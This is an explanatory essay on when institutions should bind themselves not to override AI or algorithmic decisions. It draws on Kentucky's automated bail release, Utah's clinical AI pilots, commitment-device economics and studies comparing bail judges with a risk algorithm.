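# Binding Commitments Not to Override AI Decisions, and When They Are Justified

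## What would it mean to give up the right to override an AI?

Institutions that use artificial intelligence (AI) in making decisions usually let a person overrule it. A judge may ignore a computed risk score, and a radiologist may correct the software's reading of a scan. A binding commitment not to override removes that freedom in advance for some set of cases, so the machine's decision stands even if the person on duty disagrees.

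Kentucky's courts have done something close to this with bail. After an arrest, a pretrial officer gathers information about the defendant and presents it to a judge within 24 hours, usually by phone, and the judge sets the bail conditions in a few minutes. From June 2011, judges also received a recommendation whenever the defendant's risk score fell below a cut-off, though they were free to reject it, according to *Algorithmic Help*, a summary by the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous (2023). Between 2013 and 2017, the state phased in a program under which low-risk people facing certain misdemeanor charges go free without bail and without any judge hearing about the case. Most bail reforms rely on judges to carry them out, but this one "intentionally limited judicial discretion" because judges often depart from what a reform recommends, the economist Albright (2025) writes in *No Money Bail,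 No Problems?*. From November 2015, each judge could choose whether to use the program, but it became mandatory statewide on January 1, 2017, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Release Outcomes FY 2023-2024 Statewide*.

The risk score is a statistical formula based largely on criminal history. It is much simpler than a modern AI system, but the courts faced the same kind of choice. The formula can free a defendant without a judge, but it cannot send anyone to jail, because staff must call a judge if the defendant fails any of the criteria (Darcy 2026, *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*).

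Albright compared eligible with ineligible defendants in the same counties, before and after the change. Eligible defendants spent about 42% fewer hours in jail before trial. Their rate of missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose slightly, though this could be chance. Part of the reduction in jail time came from speed, since eligible defendants didn't have to wait for a judge. These results don't show that the formula was better than the judges at telling risky defendants from safe ones. The program automatically released a whole class of defendants without bail, which judges could have ordered themselves. Judges usually set some form of bail instead, though 76% of these defendants still got out within a day of arrest.

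### Override, deference and commitment

Case-level override is a person's power to replace the AI's decision in a particular case. Kentucky's judges had this power over the 2011 recommendations but lost it for eligible defendants in 2017.

Deference means following the AI's decision instead of one's own judgment of the case. People can defer while keeping every right to overrule the AI. A judge who would have released the defendant anyway is agreeing with the risk score, not deferring to it. Advice can shift decisions a good deal without binding anyone. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases, though judges remained free to decide otherwise.

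A binding precommitment is an arrangement, made in advance and hard to undo, that removes or restricts the ability to override an AI's decisions in individual cases. It is a type of what economists call a commitment device, a means by which people restrict their own later choices to get a better result. A judge who resolves on Monday to follow the score all week is not bound, because the judge can freely drop the plan on Tuesday. The definition also includes arrangements that make overrides harder without abolishing them.

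### Overruling one decision and withdrawing the whole system

People who discuss "human control" of AI tend to conflate two powers. Case-level override is the power to override an individual decision, while system-level withdrawal is the power to suspend, correct or remove the AI system as a whole.

Different people can hold different powers to override the same AI, and they may use different evidence and act on different timescales. Consider software that looks for bleeding in head scans. Under the scheme in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist who spots a mistake changes the report for that patient. A governance committee, looking at errors across many patients, may restrict the software to certain groups. A clinical lead may suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor. The radiologist only has to judge one scan correctly,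 but the committee has to identify a pattern of errors, which may take weeks of data.

An institution can therefore give up case-level override and keep system-level withdrawal, as Kentucky has. Its release protocol rests on an order of the state's Supreme Court, which can amend or rescind the order, although a trial judge cannot set it aside in an individual case. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) makes the same distinction for medicine. On its five-level scale of clinical autonomy, the important boundary is where software begins to carry out actions without a clinician authorizing each case. Past that boundary, it still calls for controls that withhold, downgrade or suspend those actions when the conditions supporting them fail. The paper is a proposal and states explicitly that its worked examples do not establish that delegated action is safe.

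The reverse combination also exists. In Utah, the company Doctronic runs a pilot in which AI helps renew existing prescriptions. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a licensed practitioner still authorizes every request, so a person can override the AI in each case. That did not settle whether the system should be running at all, and in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the program, arguing that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient.

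The power to override individual decisions is separate from the power to withdraw the system, but the second depends partly on the first. In the scheme of Gaube and colleagues, the radiologist who corrects individual reports also tells the committee about any apparent pattern of errors. If no one reviews individual cases, the committee loses one of its main sources of information about errors. An institution that binds itself has to replace that source, for example with audits, or its formal power to withdraw the system will be useless in practice.

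### Promises, automation and rubber stamps

People can let a machine decide without human review and still keep the right to override it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses the example of a spam filter. The filter sorts messages automatically, but a user can move one back to the inbox. The same goes for the three health pilots that Utah approved in October 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that they could eventually supply care plans and medications without human review. If a clinic could bring review back at any time without breaking a rule or agreement, it has automated a task without making a binding commitment.

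Economic theory often treats commitment and automation as the same thing. *Adversarial Elicitation*, a 2026 paper on how far a decision maker should tie themselves to a rule, measures commitment on a scale from 0 to 1, and equates 0 with human decision makers alone and 1 with a fully automated system. This is harmless in a model where it matters only whether the rule is followed. In a real institution, someone will eventually want to depart from the rule, and then it matters a great deal whether doing so has consequences.

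Rubber-stamping is the opposite situation: the right to overrule exists and goes unused. A bank employee may have full authority to reject the computer's verdict on a loan and yet lack the time, the context or the skill to form a view of the applicant. A draft law on clinical AI that Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted in November 2026 tries to say when review is more than this. As Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) sets out, a licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. Five practices do not count:

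- spot checks that cover some outputs and skip the rest
- review that comes too late, when the patient already has the result
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork is filled in, and nothing more
- a default under which the AI's decision takes effect if no clinician steps in
- sign-off by someone too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to assess the case properly

In a still worse case, the right to overrule has no effect. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call such options "pseudo-options" and give the example of a stop button that does not work.

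A bound court and a rubber-stamping court may look the same from outside, since the machine's decision goes through in both. But in the rubber-stamping court, the person who approves the decisions is blamed for errors they had no real chance to catch, a danger Gaube and colleagues describe as responsibility without agency. No one there has decided which cases the machine handles well enough to be left alone. The court can also start overriding the machine again at any moment, perhaps after one alarming case in the news, with no check on whether the new overrides are any good.

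### What a commitment has to specify

A statement such as "we will follow the AI" is binding only if it specifies who must comply, which cases it covers, how long it lasts and what enforces it.

In Kentucky the commitment binds trial judges and the pretrial staff, who must check every defendant for eligibility. The state's judiciary bound itself through its highest court, but not every judge chose to be bound. A commitment also has to cover everyone senior enough to order an override. If a hospital forbids its ward doctors to overrule the software but the head of the department can still tell them to, the hospital has only moved the power to override from the doctors to the department head.

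The commitment's coverage should match the AI's competence boundary, which is the stated set of cases and conditions in which the AI has performed well enough for people to follow it. Kentucky's list consists mostly of criteria a clerk can look up. It includes nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanors and, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services*, certain lower-level felonies. It excludes defendants who have missed court before or broken the conditions of an earlier release. If the order had instead covered "straightforward cases", whoever decided which cases were straightforward would have regained the power to override the AI.

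A commitment can run to a fixed date or depend on a trigger, a condition set in advance that starts, suspends or ends deference. Kentucky's protocol has been mandatory for nearly ten years. Utah's draft would allow clinical systems to act before any review only under a temporary agreement with the state, with regular audits. With modern AI, unlike a fixed bail formula, the vendor may replace the model while the commitment is running. A promise to follow this year's version is a weak reason to follow next year's, so the terms need to name the version they cover. The Utah draft would require hospitals to record which version of each tool they run.

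Enforcement can come from a superior's order, a contract, a financial penalty, or the design of the workflow. Kentucky has an order, but the workflow may constrain judges more from day to day, because staff release an eligible defendant without phoning a judge, who then has no occasion to object. Many commitments also contain an escape clause, a stated exception that lets the bound party depart from the terms, usually with some penalty or burden.

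### Two opposite errors

Whether it is wise to give up the right to override an AI depends partly on how people use that right. They sometimes overrule the AI when they shouldn't and sometimes fail to overrule it when they should.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. For example, a manager sees a sales forecast miss badly once and goes back to guessing, even though the guesses are wrong more often. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes an influential set of studies in which people who saw an algorithm make mistakes then relied more on human judgment than on the algorithm.

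Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. For example, a doctor might miss an otherwise obvious bleed on a scan because the software didn't flag it.

Researchers still disagree about how common each error is. About 75% of studies find algorithm aversion, most strongly among highly trained experts, according to an article in the medical journal *JAMA* that Physicians Practice (2026) summarizes. That article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues for letting AI work without physicians, and the figure helps its case. Logg and colleagues also cite experiments that found the opposite. In one, people working on logic problems agreed more with an argument when they believed it came from an "expert system" than when they believed it came from a human. In a follow-up, the preference persisted even after people saw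 the system make mistakes. Both tendencies are real, and an institution cannot tell from the literature alone which one its staff will show.

An organization needs to find out whether its staff are prone to algorithm aversion or automation bias, because a binding precommitment affects the two very differently. It directly remedies algorithm aversion by blocking the bad overrides, but it does nothing about automation bias, since staff who were already letting the machine's errors through would now be required to. Automation bias does show that the right to overrule may be worth less than it appears. The organization may therefore lose less by giving up that right, but this is not a reason to give it up.

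Nearly everyone who writes rules for AI wants a human to be able to overrule it. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them (BMJ Future Health, 2026). *Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026) argues instead that decision makers who recognize how poorly they judge when to trust an AI should bind themselves in advance to defer to it. This proposal conflicts most with calls for case-by-case approval, like those from these health bodies. A regulator who asked only that people be able to monitor an AI and shut it off could accept what Kentucky did.

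## How can removing an option lead to better decisions?

On the face of it, nobody should want to give up the right to override an AI. A doctor who may overrule the software can also choose to follow it every time, so she can do at least as well as a doctor who must follow it. Jon Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), a chapter on why people sometimes restrict their own freedom, treats wanting more options as the normal case. Most people would rather have more money than less, and more job offers than fewer.

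Economists faced the same puzzle when they debated whether central banks should follow fixed rules. Milton Friedman, for example, wanted the money supply to grow at a constant rate. But as Fischer (1988) explains in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, central bankers with full discretion can follow any rule that works well and still be free to change course.

The menu argument depends on three assumptions: the person choosing can tell which option is best, she will still want the same things when she chooses, and nobody else behaves differently because she has the option. If any of these fails, removing an option can leave her better off.

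### Predictable error and the break-even rule

Suppose a clinic's records show that its doctors are usually wrong when they overrule the software. Each doctor still thinks her override is right when she makes it, and it is hard to keep the whole record in mind with one patient in the room. The clinic can take the whole record into account by adopting a rule against overrides in advance. It wouldn't need this commitment if the records were enough to make the doctors stop overriding.

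Whether the clinic should bind its doctors depends on how often their overrides are right and on what is at stake. Take a decision with two possible answers, such as releasing or detaining a defendant. If the AI was wrong, overriding it avoids some harm, H. If the AI was right, overriding it causes some harm, h. Let p be the share of overrides that are right. The average override then avoids pH and causes (1 − p)h, so free override does more good than harm when

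pH > (1 − p)h, or equivalently p > h/(H + h).

The fraction h/(H + h) is the break-even override accuracy. If the share of right overrides is below it, binding is better.

When the two possible errors are equally harmful, overrides break even if they are right half the time. Suppose instead that missing a bleed on a head scan is nine times as bad as ordering a needless second scan. A radiologist who overrules the software then needs to be right only 10% of the time when it reports no bleed, but 90% of the time when it reports one. So it might make sense to let the same radiologist overrule the software when it reports no bleed but not when it reports one. Kentucky's bail formula, which can only release people, is similarly one-sided.

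Suppose the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and staff override it 120 times, 20 of them rightly. The 20 corrections reduce the errors to 30, but the other 100 overrides turn right decisions into wrong ones, raising the total to 130. The overrides avoid harm of 20H and cause harm of 100h, so free override is still better if H is more than five times h, even though a manager who counted only errors would end it. The formula gives the same threshold, since one override in six was right and h/(H + h) equals one sixth when H is exactly 5h.

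H is an average, and a few cases can dominate it. Suppose 19 of the 20 right overrides each avoided a harm equal to h, while the last one prevented a disaster 90 times as bad. Together they avoided 109h, against the 100h that the wrong overrides caused. Without that single case they would have avoided only 19h, and binding would have been far better. An institution that estimates H from a few months of records could easily miss a case like that. (Irreversible disasters raise a further problem, because waiting for better information then has a value of its own.)

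The rule leaves out the 30 errors that staff failed to catch, because they happen whether or not staff may override. It also leaves out the cost of having people review 1,000 cases, which counts in favor of binding. And it treats the cases as fixed, although people outside the institution may act differently once they learn that the AI's decisions are final.

### When people want something different later

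Sometimes a person has her facts right but, when the time comes to choose, wants something she didn't want before. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears and tie him to the mast, so that they will sail on however much he begs. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) describes two travelers who both know they will want to watch a late movie at their hotel. One looks forward to it and makes sure the room has a television. The other asks for a room without one because he knows he will want to watch.

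It is harder to say why anyone should side with the earlier self. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Schelling's hard case is Captain Ahab in an old film of *Moby Dick*. Ahab understands the medical stakes and pleads clearly for the sailors to stop, but they hold him down while the ship's blacksmith sears the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Schelling thinks they were right and expects readers to agree. He also warns that people who think about such questions aren't impartial. He himself writes only when he is awake, for example, so his writing leaves out the view of the self that would rather stay in bed.

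The same doubt applies to an AI commitment. Suppose a hospital committee decides, in a calm meeting, that software will allocate intensive care beds. At three in the morning, a doctor has a patient in front of her whom the software has turned down. She may be giving this patient too much weight and the ones she can't see too little. If so, she is like the drunk self and the committee is like the sober one, and Ulysses' example supports binding her. But she may instead have noticed something the committee never thought of, and then the example doesn't support binding her.

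One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the committee foresaw this particular wish and decided in advance to discount it, as Ulysses did when he predicted that he would beg to be untied. His example doesn't justify a commitment that covers situations nobody predicted.

The analogy is also weak because the committee members don't work the night shift, so they are binding other people. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to the book that contains *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster (2000) describes changing his mind about constitutions after his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, objected that political actors only ever want to tie other people's hands. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. Kentucky's Supreme Court likewise mostly bound trial judges. An institution that binds its staff therefore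 can't defend the arrangement as something the staff wanted for themselves, and has to show that patients, defendants or the public do better.

### Pressure from outside

Even someone who judges well and never wavers can gain from having fewer options if others are trying to influence her. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls the idea that made him famous, which is that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". Nobody can push a negotiator into a concession she has no power to make.

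A loan officer who may overrule the credit model will hear from the applicant's cousin, the local mayor and perhaps her own boss. If everyone knows that she can't change the result, they have no reason to call. Friedman made a similar argument for monetary rules, which he thought would help a central bank resist pressure from politicians. Fischer calls this a worthy purpose but says it fits badly with a general preference for democratic decisions. The loan officer's commitment has the same drawback, because it also blocks pressure from an applicant whom the model has wrongly refused, unless he can complain elsewhere.

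A commitment can also help the party that makes it while harming others. Many firms let software set their prices. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) explains that if this software is costly or slow to change, it can make a firm's threat to punish price-cutting rivals believable. Rivals who believe the threat keep their prices high. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) gives a reason to expect that an override would weaken this effect, since a seller who is free to depart from a colluding algorithm may charge less than it recommends. Removing the override would then help the sellers and harm their customers.

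### Promises that others must believe

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that choosing the best action at each moment can produce a worse result than following a rule, even when everyone agrees on the goal and policymakers know exactly what their actions will do. Until then, the usual arguments for rules were that policymakers knew too little or served special interests. Barro writes that if a policymaker was smart and well-meaning, there was no obvious case for restricting her choices.

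Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody build there, but once houses stand on it, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government then pays for the dams. If the government could have committed itself to refusing, or had banned the houses, society could have avoided both costs. Each of the government's decisions is sensible if the houses are taken as given, but its mistake is to take them as given, because people built them expecting the government to protect them.

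Kydland and Prescott apply the same reasoning to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government that picks the best policy each year is therefore always tempted to create a little more inflation than people expect. People come to expect the extra inflation, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment.

In an AI version, a public lender might pay for building projects in stages and use AI to judge whether each has met its targets. The lender announces that any project that misses a target will get no more money. But once a building is half finished, it often makes sense to finish it. Builders know this and take the targets less seriously. If the lender's staff can't overrule the AI's verdict, builders have more reason to believe the threat, and fewer of them miss their targets.

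The break-even rule gives the wrong answer here. Once a building is half-finished, every override might be right, so overrides would be 100% accurate and the rule would favor allowing them freely. The damage comes from builders who slack off because they expect an override, and it never shows up in the record of whether each override was right. The argument holds even if the AI judges no better than the staff. A plain deadline might work just as well if the targets are simple enough to write down.

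People can also respond to a commitment by gaming it. *Adversarial Elicitation* models a decision maker who relies on reports from someone with private information, such as a borrower who always wants a bigger loan. The lender can't check the reports, and the borrower faces no penalty for false ones. If the lender commits to automating every decision, the borrower can make the reports uninformative, and the lender can't be sure of doing better than it would with no reports. If a human instead decides some cases, drawing her own conclusions from what borrowers say, and a suitable rule decides the rest, borrowers no longer benefit from uninformative reports, and the lender can guarantee itself a better result. The lender does best by automating most cases and leaving a few to people.

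This result is about the worst outcome the lender might face. In the same model, full commitment would be best if the lender could count on the most favorable outcome. The argument for keeping some human decisions is therefore strongest where the AI depends on what interested parties tell it, and much weaker for software that reads head scans.

### Commitment versus flexibility

So far the choice has been between full freedom and none. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study how much freedom to leave a later decision-maker who is biased but also knows something useful.

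Their main example is saving. A person divides a sum between spending now, c, and saving for later, k. A number θ measures how much she needs money now, and it might be high in a month with a large medical bill. When she plans ahead, she wants to maximize θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure how much good the money does now and later. When the time comes, she instead maximizes θU(c) + βW(k), where β is less than 1, so she gives the future too little weight.

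If other people could verify θ, a contract could set the right spending for each level of need, and she would lose nothing by committing to it. But only she sees θ, so any rule that lets her spend more in a real emergency also lets her overspend when there isn't one.

Amador and colleagues found that the best arrangement always includes some limit, because someone with need θ and bias β behaves exactly like an unbiased person with need θ/β. If the greatest possible need is 1.5 and β is 0.8, someone whose real need is 1.2 will spend like an unbiased person whose need is 1.5. Anyone with a real need above 1.2 will want to spend more than any real need could justify, so letting them choose among higher amounts has no benefit. The best cap starts to bind at a real need somewhat below 1.2. Under a further condition on how needs are distributed, the best arrangement is a simple cap with complete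 freedom beneath it, and a stronger bias calls for a tighter cap.

Removing all choice can also be best. In a version with two levels of need, low and high, everyone should get the same amount if β is no greater than the low need divided by the high need. With needs of 0.9 and 1.1, that ratio is about 0.82, so a person with a β of 0.8 should have no choice. With needs of 0.5 and 1.5, the ratio is about 0.33, and the same person should have some choice. Flexibility is worth keeping when real needs vary a lot relative to the size of the bias.

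The two sets of preferences need not belong to one person. Amador and colleagues apply the model to governments that value public spending more than citizens do, and to parents and children, because the disagreement matters and not its source. The model therefore also fits a hospital that binds its doctors, whereas the story of Ulysses did not.

Suppose software recommends a dose, and the doctor has information about the patient that the software lacks, but the hospital knows she is biased toward high doses. If the hospital could check her information, it could add it to the software's inputs. Since it can't, the model suggests letting her depart from the recommendation up to some maximum dose. Binding her fully to the recommendation makes sense only if her bias is large relative to the information only she has. If a later version of the software can process her notes, she will have less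 information that the software lacks, which weakens the case for letting her depart from its recommendation.

The model fits imperfectly because it assumes a bias in a known direction, while a doctor may err either way. It also assumes that the choice is a matter of degree, but a decision to release or detain someone has no midpoint at which to set a cap. An institution that wants to limit overrides of such decisions without banning them therefore has to make overriding more burdensome.

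### Escape clauses

*On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2017) compares penalty fees with prohibitions for people who give too little weight to the future while working through a long task. It finds that fees are strictly more powerful, partly because a large enough fee works as a ban. Fees can outperform prohibitions by a factor of up to 1/β, where β is the weight people give the future relative to the present, so the factor can reach two when β is 0.5. The best contract may even include "money-burning", a loss that benefits nobody. Ambrus and Egorov (2013) showed this in their *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, which corrected two of Amador and colleagues' results, for cases where the original paper had ruled money-burning out.

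The political economist Susanne Lohmann used this idea to design an escape clause in 1992. In her model, a government hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker responds badly to economic shocks. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, though using it would also do the government some harm. In ordinary times that harm outweighs anything the government would gain, so it leaves the banker alone. In an extreme shock the gain is larger than the harm, and the banker, expecting to be dismissed otherwise, does what the government wants.

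An institution could likewise attach a penalty to overriding an AI, large enough that people accept small disagreements and act only on large ones. Lohmann's banker, however, adjusts under threat of dismissal, so the government doesn't have to carry out the threat. A scoring formula can't anticipate an override and adjust, so people must keep looking at cases to notice the extreme ones and use the override clause.

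The Bank Act of 1844 limited how many banknotes the Bank of England could issue without gold behind them, but Britain had something like an unwritten escape clause. Fischer writes that in several crises the Bank lent beyond the legal limit, and Parliament typically indemnified it afterwards. The Bank had to break the law and hope for forgiveness, which was a serious risk but one it could accept in a panic.

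If escapes become routine, nobody will believe the commitment. The builders in the lending example would go back to missing their targets if they learned that the lender could override a decision just by filling out a short form. In a later article, *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, Lohmann looked for a solution in audience costs, the punishment an institution suffers when people see it break its word. A hospital would face audience costs if it had to publish every override.

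For ordinary errors, whether a price on overrides helps depends on which overrides it discourages. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, people made 20 right overrides and 100 wrong ones. If the price halves both numbers, 10 right and 50 wrong overrides remain, and the total is 90 errors, fewer than under free override but more than the 50 under full binding. If the price instead leaves 15 right overrides and only 10 wrong ones, the total falls to 45, fewer than under either. People pay the price when they feel sure, so an escape clause works only if they are surer when they are right, since confident people who are often wrong will keep paying.

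### What binding does to human effort

Most of the arguments above assume that what people know about each case is fixed. But learning about a case takes work, and people may do less of it if the AI will decide anyway. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model this in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*.

An organization has to choose a project, and either an employee or an AI makes the final decision. One project is best for the organization and worth B to it. Another is the employee's favorite and worth only αB to the organization, where α is at most 1. The closer α is to 1, the better the employee's interests match the organization's. The employee gets b from her favorite project and βb from the organization's. (This β is unrelated to the one in the savings model.) The other projects are bad enough that picking one blindly is worse than doing nothing.

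With probability E, the AI learns what every project is worth and then recommends the best one for the organization. The employee chooses her effort, e, which gives her a probability e of learning which project is which and lowers her own payoff by g(e). Whoever lacks the final say can still share what they know, and whoever has the final say follows that advice if they have learned nothing themselves.

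If the employee has authority, she picks her favorite when she knows it and otherwise follows the AI. The organization's expected payoff is

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

If the AI has authority, its choice stands whenever it has one, and the employee's choice counts only when the AI has come up empty. The payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

For a given level of effort, the organization does at least as well under AI authority as under employee authority. Its payoff under AI authority minus its payoff under employee authority is eE(1 − α)B, which is never negative. This gain comes from cases where the AI and the employee both know the answer and the AI picks the organization's favorite option over the employee's.

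But the employee's effort depends on whether she has authority. With authority, she benefits from her own work unless the AI would have given her something nearly as good, so she works until the cost of a little more effort, g′(e), equals (1 − Eβ)b. Without authority, her work matters only when the AI fails, so she stops when g′(e) equals (1 − E)b. Athey and colleagues say she is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". Since β is at most 1, she works no harder without authority than with it.

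To see how this plays out, let the cost of effort be e²/2, so that g′(e) is simply e. Set b at 1, E at 0.6 and β at 0.8. With authority, the employee's effort is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. Without it, her effort is 1 − 0.6 = 0.40. The organization's payoffs, as a share of B, are then:

| | Employee has authority | AI has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's effort | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Payoff when α = 0.8 | 0.704 | 0.728 |
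| Payoff when α = 0.9 | 0.756 | 0.744 |

AI authority is better at α = 0.8 but worse at α = 0.9, and the two options are equal at about α = 0.867. When the employee is well aligned, the organization gains little by stopping her from choosing her own favorite, and it loses more than that from her reduced effort. If she had kept her effort at 0.52, AI authority at α = 0.9 would have been worth 0.787, making it easily the better option.

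The paper also gives a shortcut condition for effort costs of this type. The condition implies that AI authority is always better when costs are quadratic, but it appears to invert the ratio of the two effort levels. The payoff formulas, which produce the numbers in the table, give the opposite result at α = 0.9.

The example shows the direction of the effect, but its size depends heavily on the numbers chosen. With no AI, the same employee would put in full effort and learn the answer for certain, and the organization would get 0.8 or 0.9, more than in either column. Athey and colleagues point out that an organization may prefer a less reliable AI, or none, if a better one makes its people stop trying.

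People who keep the authority to override an AI won't necessarily put in effort either. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that they may rationally accept the AI's answer even when their own would be more accurate, because the small gain isn't worth the effort of working out an answer. It proposes paying a bonus for independent decisions. A similar bonus might also keep people working under a binding commitment, at least on cases the AI can't settle. If so, it would remove much of the disadvantage of AI authority in the model.

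The basic version of the model also assumes, in the AI's favor, that an AI that knows the answer picks what the organization would want. But vendors train priorities into commercial systems. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, compared an open-weight model before and after this training. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it good reason to, and it ranked the interests of different groups differently. A company that gives such a system the final say may be replacing its employee's bias with its vendor's, which it can't correct with better prompts.

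## What happens when judges, managers and caseworkers overrule an algorithm?

To apply the break-even rule, an institution has to know how often its overrides are right, and it often can't learn this from its own records. If a judge jails a defendant whom a formula recommended releasing, nobody finds out whether he would have come to his court dates, so the court can't tell whether the judge was right. When a judge instead releases someone the formula would have held, the court soon learns whether he turns up.

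Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a child-welfare agency learns little about the families it decides not to visit. A judge may have jailed a defendant for a good reason that isn't in the data, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain in *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts. Researchers therefore can't safely fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score.

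The missing outcomes can greatly change a study's results. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates the share of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who did worse than the court's risk algorithm. When the missing outcomes were simply filled in, first with the best case and then with the worst, that share ranged from 0% to 98%.

Judges may also override a recommendation because they have different goals. A judge who thinks the recommended cut-off is too strict will release many people the formula would hold, even if she assesses their risk correctly. A fair test of her judgment has to assess whom she releases separately from how many she releases.

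### Bail judges and a points score

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, along with a recommendation. They could reject the recommendation, and did so for 12% of the low-risk defendants whom the algorithm would have released and 54% of the high-risk defendants whom it would have detained.

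Angelova and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes by comparing judges. Cases were assigned to judges close to randomly within a shift, so the judges saw similar mixes of defendants. Some judges released almost everyone, and their records show roughly how defendants behave when all of them are released. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They fitted a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7%. They then repeated this for the defendants below each risk-score cut-off to estimate the misconduct rate that the algorithm would produce at any release rate.

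They then compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared that group with the 80% who had the lowest scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does will therefore match its performance, even if she is stricter or more lenient.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than they would have by picking at random. On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, a gap equal to about 15% of the average rate. Letting the algorithm choose whom to release, without changing how many people went free, would have prevented about 300 incidents of misconduct a year.

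The raw totals also suggest that experienced judges did worse than chance, though that seems hard to believe. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those misbehaved, which is more than the 14.7% expected if they had released everyone. If both figures are right, the defendants in jail were safer on average than those released, and only about 9% of them would have misbehaved if released. That 9% is very rough. The 14.7% has a standard error of one point, and an error of that size would shift the 9% by about six points. The evidence that most judges were worse than the algorithm is stronger than the evidence that most were worse than chance.

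Angelova and colleagues got nearly the same results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent arrests, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. This suggests that the less accurate judges weren't pursuing a goal other than a low average misconduct rate. They also weren't trading accuracy for racial fairness, since the judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy tended to beat it on fairness too.

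The court's procedures may have made its judges look worse than judges elsewhere would. These judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually took less than five minutes and which the prosecutor almost never attended. A judge who questions the defendant and hears both sides has a better chance of learning something the formula leaves out.

The 2.4 points are the gain from letting the algorithm rank defendants while each judge still decides how many to release. A binding commitment would also take away that decision. In this city, that would have made little difference on average, because the algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants, compared with the judges' 83%. The estimated misconduct rate among the people it recommended releasing was 13.8%.

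### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, and luck doesn't seem to explain it. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves correlated at 0.64.

Estimates for individual judges were still noisy, so the study split the judges into those who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm and everyone else. The first group raised misconduct by 3.5 points relative to the algorithm, while the second lowered it by 1.5 points. The second group probably includes some judges who were no better than the algorithm, so the best judges may have lowered misconduct by more than 1.5 points.

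A court would have had trouble picking out the better group from their résumés. Years of experience, a law degree and having been a prosecutor did not predict which judges were in it, and neither did how often a judge overrode the algorithm. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. That was the only predictor among the several background characteristics tested, and the sample was just 62 people.

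Both groups treated the facts behind the score in much the same way but differed in how they used everything else. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had an out-of-state address or no phone number, though neither predicts misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people whose file listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, which does predict it. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, although the report had no information on what a defendant could afford. The better judges used supervision and drug and alcohol conditions more often.

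The weaker and better judges also reacted differently to news of a crime. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while released awaiting trial. Usually a different judge had released him, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendant. Yet over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

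These differences mean that a uniform ban on overrides would also stop the judges who improve on the algorithm. A court can exempt those judges only if it can identify them, and even more than three years of data was generally not enough to assess an individual judge reliably. If the court has to apply the same rule to all its judges, the choice depends on how they perform on average, and here the algorithm did better.

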